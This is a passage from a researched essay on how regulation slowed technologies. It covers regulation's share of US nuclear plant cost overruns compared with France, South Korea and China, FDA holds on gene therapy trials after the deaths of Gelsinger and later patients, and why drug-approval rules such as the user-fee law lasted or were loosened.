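Some utilities coped with the same regulator much better than others. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared government cost models for two versions of an American plant opening in 1987. The version based on the industry's typical experience had an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and took 98 months to build, while the version based on a small group of the cheapest projects had an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and took 72 months.

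With interest, the gap was $1.31 billion. Forsyth and colleagues estimated that rework caused 47.7 per cent of it, and they attributed 36.1 per cent of the rework to the regulator. That makes the regulator responsible for about 17 per cent of the gap, plus whatever interest the resulting delays added. But they based the regulator's share on an assumption, blaming the regulator for all the rework that came from starting construction with unfinished designs, although starting that way was also the utilities' choice. Koomey and Nate Hultman note in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that many utilities began construction with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete.

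Regulation can still explain why both plants cost more than one built in 1970. The difference between their costs shows how much depended on how well a company handled the rules, or on whether a new rule happened to come at a bad time during construction.

The Energy Information Administration found that utilities managing their own construction had lower costs and learned from experience. Forsyth and colleagues put the saving at 35 per cent, from a sample in which such utilities owned 18 of the 67 reactors. These utilities may have been more capable to begin with. In Komanoff's smaller and earlier sample, however, costs were higher at the six reactors that utilities had both designed and built.

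Another common explanation, that American utilities ordered too many different designs to learn to build any of them well, can't account for all of the rise in costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues followed four standard reactor designs separately and found that costs rose for all four as utilities built more of them. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants with the same reactor could still differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison doesn't rule out every effect of variety.

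### Demand and interest rates

American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s. After the oil price shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3 per cent. The slowdown badly hurt utilities that had planned ten years ahead. Demand nearly doubles in a decade at 7 per cent (1.07^10 = 1.97) but grows by only a third at 3 per cent (1.03^10 = 1.34), so a utility needs about 65 per cent less new capacity at the lower rate.

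Utilities usually aimed to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand required. Koomey calculates that the national surplus jumped to 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, and stayed at or above 30 per cent until at least 1984. With that much spare capacity, even a cheap reactor would have been hard to justify. Orders collapsed right after 1973, as the surplus grew, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after that year.

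American utilities did not return to nuclear power when they needed new plants again, and weak demand does not explain why. Cost is a better explanation, together with a 1978 law that opened the way for independent power producers. In a competitive market, investors had to bear the risk of a plant running over budget, whereas utilities had been able to pass that risk on to their customers.

Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. As inflation then fell, borrowing became expensive in real terms too, just as many delayed reactors were nearing completion. A plant that had opened on time in 1978 would have avoided most of this expense. Regulation and interest rates therefore each increased the other's effect on costs, so the added cost cannot be divided exactly between them.

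Suppose regulation doubles the cost of a $100 million plant, and higher interest then multiplies the result by 1.5, to $300 million. Regulation alone would have added $100 million and interest alone $50 million. The other $50 million of the increase arises only because both happened. Regulation's share of the total increase is 75 per cent if we attribute that $50 million to regulation, and 50 per cent if we don't.

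### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while it dealt with the accident and reviewed its rules. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, and the costs of those plants soared. IFP reports an estimate that the new requirements added 10 per cent to a new plant's labour cost and 15 per cent to its materials cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers installed steel and concrete much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979.

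The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island could not have started the American nuclear industry's decline. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The last reactor order was in 1978.

Hultman and Koomey use these dates to argue that the industry's main problems were economic. But the dates show only that the accident and the rules that followed it didn't cause the early cancellations. Regulators had been tightening their requirements for almost a decade by then, so regulation could still be partly responsible.

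The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida was still unfinished when the Three Mile Island accident happened, but it took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

The Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied its effect in 34 countries that had built reactors. After the disaster, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year. The fall was 0.7 to 1.2 in democracies and at most 0.3 in the other countries.

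They suggest that coal, oil and gas companies used the public's fear to turn politicians against a competitor. In the US Congress, donations from these companies were associated with more votes against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. The link was strongest in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other public safety issues.

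This is good evidence that the politics changed, but weaker evidence that the change stopped construction, at least in the United States. Makarin and colleagues count reactors when they start operating, many years after a utility orders them. American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, so the number of new ones was bound to fall towards zero around the end of the 1980s even without Chernobyl. Chernobyl may have prevented a revival, and it could have had a larger effect in countries that were still ordering reactors.

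Demand may also explain part of the worldwide pattern. A study that Aleh Cherp co-wrote, summarised by Lund University's environmental economics institute, IIIEE, found that nuclear power spread in the 1960s to 1980s mainly to rich or large countries where electricity use was growing quickly. By the 1990s there were no such countries left for it to enter.

### France, South Korea and China

If other countries built similar reactors without the same rise in cost, something about the United States must have been responsible. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) tested this by comparing overnight costs across seven countries. The data cover 349 reactors, or 58 per cent of all those ever built, according to a summary of the same title by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the three worked. Costs rose much faster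 in the United States than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell continuously. The study concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected this conclusion for four main reasons.

- Overnight costs leave out interest, and so hide much of the damage done by long construction.
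- The French figures came from an official study that left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. With those and interest included, the French programme cost €106 billion instead of €73 billion.
- The South Korean figures came from the national utility, and nobody had independently audited them.
- Costs fell in the early years partly because the first reactors were small demonstration plants, which say little about the large ones that followed.

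Koomey and colleagues also complained that Lovering and colleagues had not published their data, which the Breakthrough Institute now offers for download. Their other objections are reasonable, but they weaken the claim about nuclear power in general more than they weaken the comparison between countries. Koomey and colleagues agree that costs rose from the 1970s in almost every country, and adding interest would make the American record look worse too.

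*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017), which covered seven countries and 58 per cent of reactors, found that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. An American court ruling can't have directly caused this in Japan or West Germany. Other countries may have copied American safety rules, or they may all have had the same difficulties as reactors became larger and more complicated.

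France is the most useful comparison because it built many reactors based on American designs without a comparable accident. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, and at least doubled in France. If American costs would otherwise have followed the French path, causes specific to the United States multiplied them by up to five. Regulation was one of those causes. The American industry's organisation was another, because dozens of utilities each ran their own projects, while France had a single national utility.

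The rise in French costs seems to have had more to do with changes in reactor design. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that costs fell when the same French firm built the same model repeatedly. Liu and colleagues blame much of the later rise on France's decision, around the 1980s, to replace its proven American design with a national one.

South Korea first imported large reactors and later developed its own design. One company designs, builds, owns and runs all the country's plants, so it can't blame anyone else for a mistake and has little reason to repeat it. This makes the reported decline in costs plausible, but the figures come from the company itself.

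China now provides the strongest evidence that costs need not rise. Liu and colleagues compiled public data on its plants and found that construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. Chinese companies usually finish a reactor in five or six years, while French and American projects take roughly twice as long. From 2022 to 2025, China's government approved about ten new reactors a year.

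Liu and colleagues give most of the credit to China's effort to make its own components, some of which cost half as much as imported ones. They give stable regulation a secondary role, alongside cheap state loans and growing demand for electricity. China adopted more advanced safety features after the 2011 Fukushima disaster without a surge in costs, which suggests that stricter safety does not have to be ruinous if builders know what to expect. However, state-owned companies build the plants and the state also regulates them, so the data cannot separate the effect of good regulation from the effects of powerful customers and cheap loans. Liu and colleagues also advise caution in comparing costs between countries, because exchange rates and inflation differ. *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, a later Roosevelt Institute article about the study, describes the results as "a very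 mixed picture" for both optimists and pessimists.

Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that policy choices must have caused the American increase, because some countries avoided it. That seems right if policy includes who owns the utilities, how they borrow and whether they share designs. But it does not follow that safety rules mattered most.

### How much regulation can explain

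The cost of an American plant, including interest, rose by a factor of about 4.4 between those begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75 ($3,100 / $700). The industry group's claim that new requirements doubled the work implies a factor of 2 for regulation, and the 1980 study's increase of 176 per cent implies about 2.8. Dividing 4.4 by these figures leaves a rough factor of 1.6 to 2.2 for everything else. Bad management could account for much of that, since the typical plant of 1987 had an overnight cost 1.7 times that of the well-run ones.

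Regulation may therefore have doubled the cost of a reactor, or possibly more than doubled it. This is probably near the upper end of what the evidence supports, because both estimates may include safety improvements that utilities would eventually have made anyway. The 1962 drug law had a similar effect on the research cost of a new drug.

Regulation's effect on the number of reactors is harder to estimate, because slower growth in electricity demand would have sharply reduced orders after 1973 under any rules. Regulation probably had more influence on which half-built plants utilities abandoned, and on whether anyone wanted to order another when demand recovered. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, companies began only two nuclear power projects in the United States from the 1990s to 2020, and they abandoned one of them in 2017. Requirements changed for these projects too. In 2009,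 seven years after the manufacturer Westinghouse had applied for approval of the design used in both, the NRC began requiring it to withstand the impact of an aircraft. The government did not start a broad overhaul of nuclear licensing until 2025, as Lovering describes in *When Power Becomes a Liability*.

Nuclear power is a poor example of rules stifling a technology at birth, because the most damaging requirements came when the American industry already had dozens of expensive plants under construction. Much of the damage came from having to rebuild those plants. Reactors had needed two approvals since the 1950s, and the industry grew quickly under that system for most of the 1960s. Utilities ordered a record 41 reactors in 1973, two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, when a construction permit already took more than twice as long as before. The regulator's revisions to its guides peaked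 in 1978, and the rules that followed Three Mile Island came after the last order.

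## Gene therapy and stop orders after harm

When the FDA puts a trial on clinical hold, the researcher has to stop giving patients the treatment at once, whereas a utility in the 1970s could keep building its reactor while the regulator revised the requirements. The rules that grew out of the 1962 drug law let the FDA order a hold at any time, including after someone has died.

Gene therapy usually gives a patient's cells a working copy of a gene they lack. DNA does not easily enter cells by itself, so researchers put it in a vector, typically a virus altered so that it carries the new gene and cannot multiply. They can inject the vector into the patient, or take cells out, add the vector to them in a laboratory and put them back.

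Each type of virus has its own dangers. Adenoviruses, some of which cause colds, get into many kinds of cell but provoke the immune system. Retroviruses insert their genes permanently into a cell's DNA, so the treatment can last, but the new gene may land somewhere harmful. Adeno-associated virus (AAV) is small and not known to cause disease, though large doses can be dangerous.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

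Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs kept it under control. The trial he joined at the University of Pennsylvania was meant to find a safe dose for babies with the severe form, which often kills them soon after birth, and did not offer him a cure. The NIH advisory committee that the Berg letter had called for reviewed the plan in 1995 and let it proceed.

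On 13 September 1999 doctors infused trillions of adenovirus particles into the artery leading to Gelsinger's liver. He was the eighteenth volunteer and was in the highest-dose group. The virus set off a severe immune reaction, his organs failed, and he died four days after the infusion.

Federal investigators found several breaches of the trial's own rules. Gelsinger's ammonia level shortly before treatment was above the limit for taking part. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have stopped and consulted the FDA. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a related vector. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company that helped fund the institute, and both he and the university owned shares in the company.

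The trial never resumed. In January 2000 the FDA put all of the institute's human trials (fewer than ten) on hold, and in May the university announced that the institute would stop running human trials altogether. In March the FDA and the NIH announced that researchers everywhere would have to submit plans for monitoring their trials. The existing rules had been failing badly. When the NIH checked trials that used adenoviruses, it found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

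Wilson settled a civil case with the Justice Department in 2005, without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted restrictions on work with human volunteers until 2010. The university and a children's hospital in Washington that had taken part each paid a little over $500,000.

### Leukaemia after a cure

In 2000 doctors in Paris reported using gene therapy to treat boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency, who are born with almost no working immune system and usually die in infancy without a bone marrow transplant. The doctors took out bone marrow cells, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and put the cells back. *Progress and setbacks* (Kapoor and Klueter, 2020) calls this the first definitive cure by gene therapy using a viral vector.

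In 2002 two of the boys developed leukaemia. The vector had inserted itself near LMO2, a gene that can cause cancer if it is switched on at the wrong time. Eventually, five of the 20 children treated in Paris and London developed leukaemia, and one of them died.

The FDA halted three similar American trials after the first case. In January 2003, after the second, it halted 27 more American trials that used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells. An advisory committee met at the end of February, and in April the agency began letting trials resume case by case. Children with the immune disorder could take part only if they had no good alternative. When a third French boy fell ill, the agency again halted three trials in early 2005.

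| FDA action | Trials affected | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on Gelsinger's trial, 1999 | 1 | Permanent |
| Hold on the Pennsylvania institute, January 2000 | Fewer than 10 | Permanent in effect, because the university ended the institute's human trials |
| Holds after the first leukaemia case, autumn 2002 | 3 | At least several months |
| Holds after the second case, January 2003 | 27 | About three months for the first trials to resume, longer for others |

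British regulators considered the same evidence in 2002 and let the London trial continue. For a child without a matching bone marrow donor, the alternatives could be more dangerous than the gene therapy. One of the ten children in that trial developed leukaemia in 2007.

### Whether the field stalled for a decade

People often say that these events set gene therapy back by ten years. One way to check is to use the *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s database of gene therapy trials worldwide. The figures below are rounded to the nearest five because the totals shift slightly as the journal updates its records.

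| Year | New trials | Year | New trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 65 | 2003 | 85 |
| 1996 | 50 | 2004 | 100 |
| 1997 | 80 | 2005 | 110 |
| 1998 | 70 | 2006 | 115 |
| 1999 | 115 | 2007 | 90 |
| 2000 | 95 | 2008 | 120 |
| 2001 | 110 | 2009 | 80 |
| 2002 | 100 | 2010 | 90 |

The number of new gene therapy trials fell by about a quarter between 1999 and 2003, and was back at its 1999 level by 2006. Even in 2003, researchers began more trials than in any year before 1999. But the field had been growing quickly, from an average of about 66 new trials a year in 1995–98 to 115 in 1999. From 2000 to 2010 the average was about 100. It is therefore fair to say that the field "stalled" if that means it stopped growing, but research continued.

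The apparent size of the loss depends heavily on how 1999 is interpreted. If that year showed where the field was heading, the field lost a great deal of growth. If 1999 was an outlier and 1998 was more typical, the supposedly lost decade was busier than the years before it.

The database also counts a first test on six patients the same as a large trial that could support an approval. Most trials were small early ones, and about two-thirds were for cancer rather than inherited diseases like Gelsinger's, so the total could hold steady even without progress towards usable treatments.

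Gene therapy approvals came late, but this is weaker evidence of a stall than it seems. China approved an adenovirus-based cancer treatment in 2003, but the European Medicines Agency did not recommend its first gene therapy, Glybera, until 2012, and the FDA approved its first in 2017. Drug development is slow, so a treatment that entered trials in 1999 might not have reached the market until about 2010 even if nothing had gone wrong. No regulator had approved a gene therapy before 1999, so there is also no earlier approval rate to compare with.

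### Companies left and public laboratories stayed

Kapoor and Klueter used patents to compare the effort going into gene therapy and another new kind of medicine, monoclonal antibodies. Spending would be a better measure, but organisations rarely publish what they spend on a particular technology. Monoclonal antibodies are copies of a single antibody (a protein the immune system uses to recognise a target), designed to attach to one specific thing in the body.

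Antibody drugs had their own setbacks about a decade earlier. Fifteen of 16 leading candidates had failed in trials by the start of the 1990s. Europe approved an antibody called Centoxin for sepsis in 1991, but the FDA refused it, and its maker withdrew it in Europe at the end of 1992 after unexpectedly high death rates in some patients. ReoPro, another antibody from the same company, won approval in the United States and Europe in 1994. By 2012, five of the world's ten best-selling drugs were monoclonal antibodies.

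Kapoor and Klueter dated each field's bad years from its history, and checked the dates by measuring the balance of positive and negative words in over 7,000 newspaper and scientific journal articles. They then followed each organisation's patent applications for three years after the bad period ended. Established companies are those founded before 1976, the year Genentech began. The table's figures for each group are the study's regression coefficients converted into percentages. For example, a coefficient of −0.34 means patents fell to e^−0.34, or 71 per cent, of their previous rate.

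| Change in patents after the setbacks | Gene therapy, 2003–05 | Antibodies, 1993–95 |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | −11% | −24% |
| Established drug companies | −23% | −33% |
| Newer biotechnology companies | −29% | −15% (could be chance) |
| Public laboratories | +15% | −14% (could be chance) |

Large drug companies and specialist firms both cut back on gene therapy, while universities and other public laboratories did more. Merck and Pfizer shrank or sold their units, and specialists such as Introgen Therapeutics and Vical reduced their work or left the field.

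Companies listed on the stock market reacted much more strongly than privately financed ones. By the same conversion, listed companies' gene therapy patents fell by 30 per cent, while those of privately financed companies fell by 6 per cent, which could have been chance. Listed companies' antibody patents rose by 23 per cent in the same years, which suggests that some of the money moved from gene therapy to antibodies.

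The dot-com crash also came in 2000–02 and could have reduced funding for any risky science. Kapoor and Klueter think the crash was not the main cause of the decline, because antibody patents did not fall. Relative to antibodies, gene therapy patents fell by about 20 per cent (e^−0.22 = 0.80) instead of 11. That comparison probably overstates the loss, because antibodies were gaining some of what gene therapy was losing. The starting period, 1998 to 2002, biases the estimate the other way, because it includes the bad years, when some companies may already have been cutting back.

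### Orders, investors, reputation and unsafe vectors

Four things could have caused the slowdown: the FDA's formal orders, frightened investors, damage to the field's reputation, and vectors that were not yet safe enough to use. All four came within about three years, which makes their effects hard to separate, but there is some evidence about each.

The direct effect of the orders looks small. If each of the 30 trials halted in 2002 and early 2003 had been delayed three months, the delays would have totaled seven and a half years. Some trials were delayed longer, and the Pennsylvania trials never resumed. But researchers around the world were starting roughly 100 new trials a year, and the large holds applied to one technique in one country.

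The orders may have done more damage by deterring people. New monitoring requirements cost money, and a company planning a trial had to consider that the FDA might halt it because a patient was harmed in someone else's trial. But fear of holds should have affected universities as well as companies, and public laboratories increased their patenting. This evidence is not conclusive, because a laboratory can invent and patent a vector without testing it on anyone, while a company needs trials to have something to sell.

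The FDA applies the same rules to listed and private companies, so investors are a better explanation for the difference between them. Patenting also held up better in countries where it was harder to move capital. Gene therapy patents rose by about 10 per cent in those countries, which include France, Japan and China, but fell to about 75 per cent of their earlier rate where capital moved easily, as in the United States, Britain and Switzerland. The leukaemia cases happened in France, so nearness to the harm does not explain the pattern.

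American organisations cut back more than others even after Kapoor and Klueter allowed for the ease of moving capital. The FDA's orders could explain the difference, since they applied only to American trials. But Gelsinger's death, which received enormous publicity in the United States, may also have frightened Americans more than others.

Reputational damage is the hardest of the four to isolate, because bad press also influences investors. The tone of articles about gene therapy turned sharply negative from 1999 to 2002 and then slowly recovered. If the field's reputation had driven away large numbers of scientists, public laboratories should have suffered too. Wilson's case shows how severe the damage could be for an individual, but the overall pattern suggests that reputation affected the field mainly through funding.

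Wilson has argued that gene therapy was headed for a setback even without Gelsinger's death. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the history of antibodies supports it. Regulators never ordered a general halt to antibody trials, yet disappointing results were enough to make antibody patents fall by more than gene therapy patents did. The antibody field recovered quickly because it soon had a product that worked, while gene therapy had nothing comparable for years.

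Antibodies also had a disaster later, in 2006, when six volunteers suffered multiple organ failure after taking an experimental antibody from the company TeGenero. Coverage turned very negative that year but recovered almost immediately. Doctors were already using several successful antibodies, so people could treat the accident as a problem with one drug. Gene therapy had no successful products in 1999 to reassure people.

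The vectors were probably the main reason recovery took so long. A retrovirus that gives leukaemia to a quarter of the children treated with it might be acceptable for a fatal disease, but hardly for haemophilia. Lifting the FDA's orders in 2003 would not have made the vectors safer. It might have led to more children with no alternative being cured, and to more cases of leukaemia.

### What researchers did in the slow years

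Much of the work went into better vectors. Researchers removed the parts of retroviruses that were most likely to switch on neighbouring genes. Doctors tested one redesigned vector in nine boys with the same immune disorder as the children in Paris, and reported in 2014 that none had yet developed leukaemia. They still needed to follow the boys for longer, because leukaemia had taken years to appear in some earlier patients.

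Wilson's laboratory could still work with animals, and in the early 2000s it isolated new types of AAV from monkeys and people. One of them, AAV9, carries the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019. The setbacks gave people a strong reason to pursue AAV, which researchers had already been testing in patients since the 1990s.

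Public laboratories did a large share of this work. Kapoor and Klueter attribute many of the later approvals to these laboratories' persistence, and report that established companies often returned by partnering with them, as Novartis did with the University of Pennsylvania. The technology had improved by the time investors came back. The slow years therefore delayed some treatments and improved others, and a count of trials doesn't measure either effect.

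### Deaths linked to Elevidys

AAV has its own risks at high doses. Elevidys, made by the American company Sarepta Therapeutics, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. It uses a type of AAV to deliver a gene for a shortened version of the protein these boys lack. The FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023.

Two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after taking Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure* reports that the deaths became public in March and June 2025. On 17 July, the media revealed that a 51-year-old man had died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same virus and targeted limb-girdle muscular dystrophy.

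The next day, the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. It also withdrew a special status it had given Sarepta's vector as a platform for several drugs. Sarepta obeyed the order to halt the trials but refused the request to stop shipping Elevidys.

Three days later Sarepta changed its mind, and it paused all American shipments from the end of 22 July, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025). Sarepta Therapeutics' *FDA Informs Sarepta That It Recommends That Sarepta Remove Its Pause* (2025) reports that on 28 July the FDA told the company it could resume supplying patients who could walk. In the meantime, American and Brazilian investigators had concluded that Elevidys did not cause the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes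 Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

The pause lasted six days for these patients but became permanent for patients who could not walk. Sarepta had stopped supplying them in June, and in November the FDA (2025) removed them from the drug's approved use. The agency also added its most prominent safety warning and required the company to follow 200 patients for at least a year after treatment.

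The FDA's holds on the limb-girdle trials stopped very little ongoing work. Global Genes reports that on 16 July, two days before the FDA's order, Sarepta had announced it was pausing all but one of its limb-girdle programmes as part of a restructuring. The remaining programme had already finished treating patients in its trial. Attributing every trial stopped after 18 July to the FDA would therefore include decisions the company had already made, although the order did mean that Sarepta could no longer reverse them on its own.

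The commercial damage outlasted the pause. A year later, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) described falling sales of Elevidys and growing competition. The narrower approval must have reduced sales somewhat, but doctors' and parents' fear of liver failure would have reduced them too.

The 2025 response was faster and narrower than the one in 2003. The agency targeted one company's vector and left other companies' AAV trials alone, whereas in 2003 it had halted a whole class of trials after two cases of cancer in another country. This was partly because in 2003 any retrovirus that inserted genes into blood stem cells could plausibly have caused leukaemia, while by 2025 doctors had given AAV treatments to thousands of patients and knew more about which doses were risky and which patients were at risk.

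### Deaths in China

In China, doctors at major hospitals can test some new treatments after a local review, without the national drug regulator's approval. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that these investigator-initiated trials have surged in recent years and helped speed up the development of cell and gene therapies.

In March 2025, a six-year-old girl at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai received an experimental treatment meant to correct a mutation that affected her development but did not threaten her life. She died within days from a severe immune reaction, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* reports that the hospital paid a modest fine to a local health authority, and that the lead researcher, Zilong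 Qiu, faced no public penalty at the time. Qiu's team published its results in *Nature* in February 2026 without mentioning her death.

The journal *Science* and the website Retraction Watch revealed the girl's death in July. *Chinese scientist faces probe after girl dies ‘after experimental gene therapy’* (Yang, 2026) reported that within days Shanghai Jiao Tong University was investigating. In August, the company HuidaGene Therapeutics disclosed that a child with Duchenne muscular dystrophy had died a year earlier after a high dose of an AAV treatment. A third death, in a trial of a RiboX Therapeutics treatment, also came to light.

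The government's findings about the girl's trial closely resembled those in Gelsinger's case. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that the scientists had not flagged warning signs from a study in monkeys or other primates, that the consent documents did not highlight the risk of death, and that some researchers had not disclosed conflicts of interest. The hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial without enough evidence of safety. In November the authorities fired two researchers, barred them from government science projects for five years, and disciplined several others.

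That was 20 months after the girl died, but less than four months after her death became public. American regulators stopped Gelsinger's trial as soon as they learned of his death, and took about four months to halt the rest of the institute's trials. The Chinese delay came mostly from secrecy. Stop orders depend on somebody reporting the harm to an authority willing to act, whereas a regulator that requires advance approval can examine the animal results before anyone takes the treatment.

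China had begun tightening its rules before the deaths became public. Regulations that took effect in May 2026 limit these trials to top-tier hospitals, set stricter manufacturing standards and increase penalties. Shanghai has since begun special inspections, and two members of the US Congress have urged the FDA to look harder at data from Chinese trials.

It is not yet clear whether Chinese hospitals are starting fewer trials. The timing of any fall may eventually help to show its cause. If the number of new trials fell from May, mainly at hospitals that the new regulations exclude, the regulations would be the likely reason. If it fell from August, and at the top hospitals too, the deaths, the publicity and the inspections would be more likely reasons.

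## Why some slowing rules lasted and others were loosened

Some rules slow a field for months and others for decades. In 2003, after about three months, the FDA began lifting its halt on gene therapy trials that used retroviruses. By contrast, the agency has required proof that drugs work for more than sixty years, and a ban on civil supersonic flight over American land dates from 1973.

### Text, enforcement and damage

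A rule can last on paper, in how officials apply it, or in the damage it leaves behind, and these can end at different times. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, for example, were still in place in 2015 but by then held back little research.

The damage from a rule can continue after it is repealed or no longer enforced, because skilled workers retire, suppliers close and investors put their money elsewhere. Suppose a field stops hiring and loses 5 per cent of its skilled workers each year. It has 60 per cent of them left after ten years and 21 per cent after thirty, and repealing the rule at that point does not immediately bring back the rest.

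### Why repeal is difficult

Political scientists use the term "veto point" for a place where one actor can block a change, such as a congressional committee, the Senate, the president or a court. If five actors must all agree to a proposal, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the proposal succeeds only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5).

New restrictions have to pass the same veto points, but a disaster can get everyone to support them for a few months, as thalidomide did in 1962. Delay rarely has that effect. Parents of children harmed by thalidomide knew what had happened to them and which company to blame, but someone who dies while a useful drug is awaiting approval usually doesn't know the drug exists.

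The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little. Companies waiting for approval are that kind of small group, but established ones may not want an easier process. When the FDA relaxed its requirements for medical devices, the least experienced makers increased their submissions most, so established companies gained new competitors.

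### Patients who knew what they were waiting for

AIDS patients were an exception. They had a diagnosis, many belonged to existing gay organisations, and they followed the experimental drugs closely enough to know which ones they could not get.

The FDA had shown that it could move quickly. In a trial of AZT, the first effective drug against HIV, 19 patients on the placebo died, compared with one on the drug. The agency approved AZT in March 1987, less than four months after its manufacturer applied. But other drugs were still in trials, and few patients could expect to live long enough to see the results.

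In October 1988 more than a thousand people, led by the activist group ACT UP, protested outside the FDA's headquarters. Later that month the agency issued rules to speed up the testing of drugs for life-threatening diseases. Officials had started work on those rules before the protest, so it cannot have been the only cause.

The larger change was accelerated approval, which the FDA made a formal procedure in December 1992. It allows a drug for a serious disease to be approved if the company shows that it improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For HIV this was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells the virus destroys. Researchers can see a change in that number within weeks or months, whereas a difference in survival may take years to appear. After approval, the company must run further trials to confirm the benefit.

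Trials meant to confirm a drug's benefit can finish years after its approval. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019, a larger trial showed that it did not work, but the agency did not withdraw approval until 2023. By then, Congress had given the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

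### Fees, deadlines and safety

While accelerated approval changed the evidence that some companies needed, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 changed how long every company waited for a decision. Drug makers agreed to pay fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers. In return, the agency accepted targets for how quickly it acted on applications, though it could still reject them. By 1997 it was to act on 90 per cent of standard applications within twelve months and 90 per cent of priority applications within six.

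Unlike the 1984 deadline for generic drugs, these targets were tied to the agency's funding. The fee law expires every five years, so an agency that performed badly would have to ask Congress and the industry to renew the fees that paid its staff.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The 1993 median was close to the average in the late 1960s, so the longer waits that followed the 1962 law had lasted about thirty years.

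Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the fee law produced economic gains of $14 billion to $31 billion. They converted this into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, or $100,000 per year of life. Even on extreme assumptions, they put the loss from drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 years of life.

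The gains were therefore at least two and a half times the losses. But the estimate of gains is based on what buyers paid, which is an uncertain guide to a drug's medical value, as it was in Peltzman's study. The estimate of losses counts only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) looked for a more specific danger. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline, and that the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline as for drugs approved at other times. If 2 per cent of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10 per cent of the last-minute ones would be. Withdrawals are rare, though, so the estimate is imprecise. The plausible range for the ratio ran from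 1.3 to 27.8, or from under 3 per cent to about 36 per cent of the last-minute drugs in this example.

FDA staff disputed some of the data in a letter to the journal. Another possible explanation is that drugs with worrying evidence take longer to review and so tend to use up the available time. Even if the deadlines did cause mistakes, the law could still have saved lives overall. In that case, the sensible remedy would be to allow more flexibility near the deadline while keeping the shorter average wait.

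### The standard of proof survived

None of these reforms removed the 1962 requirement for "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Some of the people who had pressed for speed came to value that evidence. Patients had begun to get drugs sooner, but their doctors did not know when to start them or how to combine them. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, infuriated other activists by urging the FDA to require a large trial before approving saquinavir, a new type of HIV drug.

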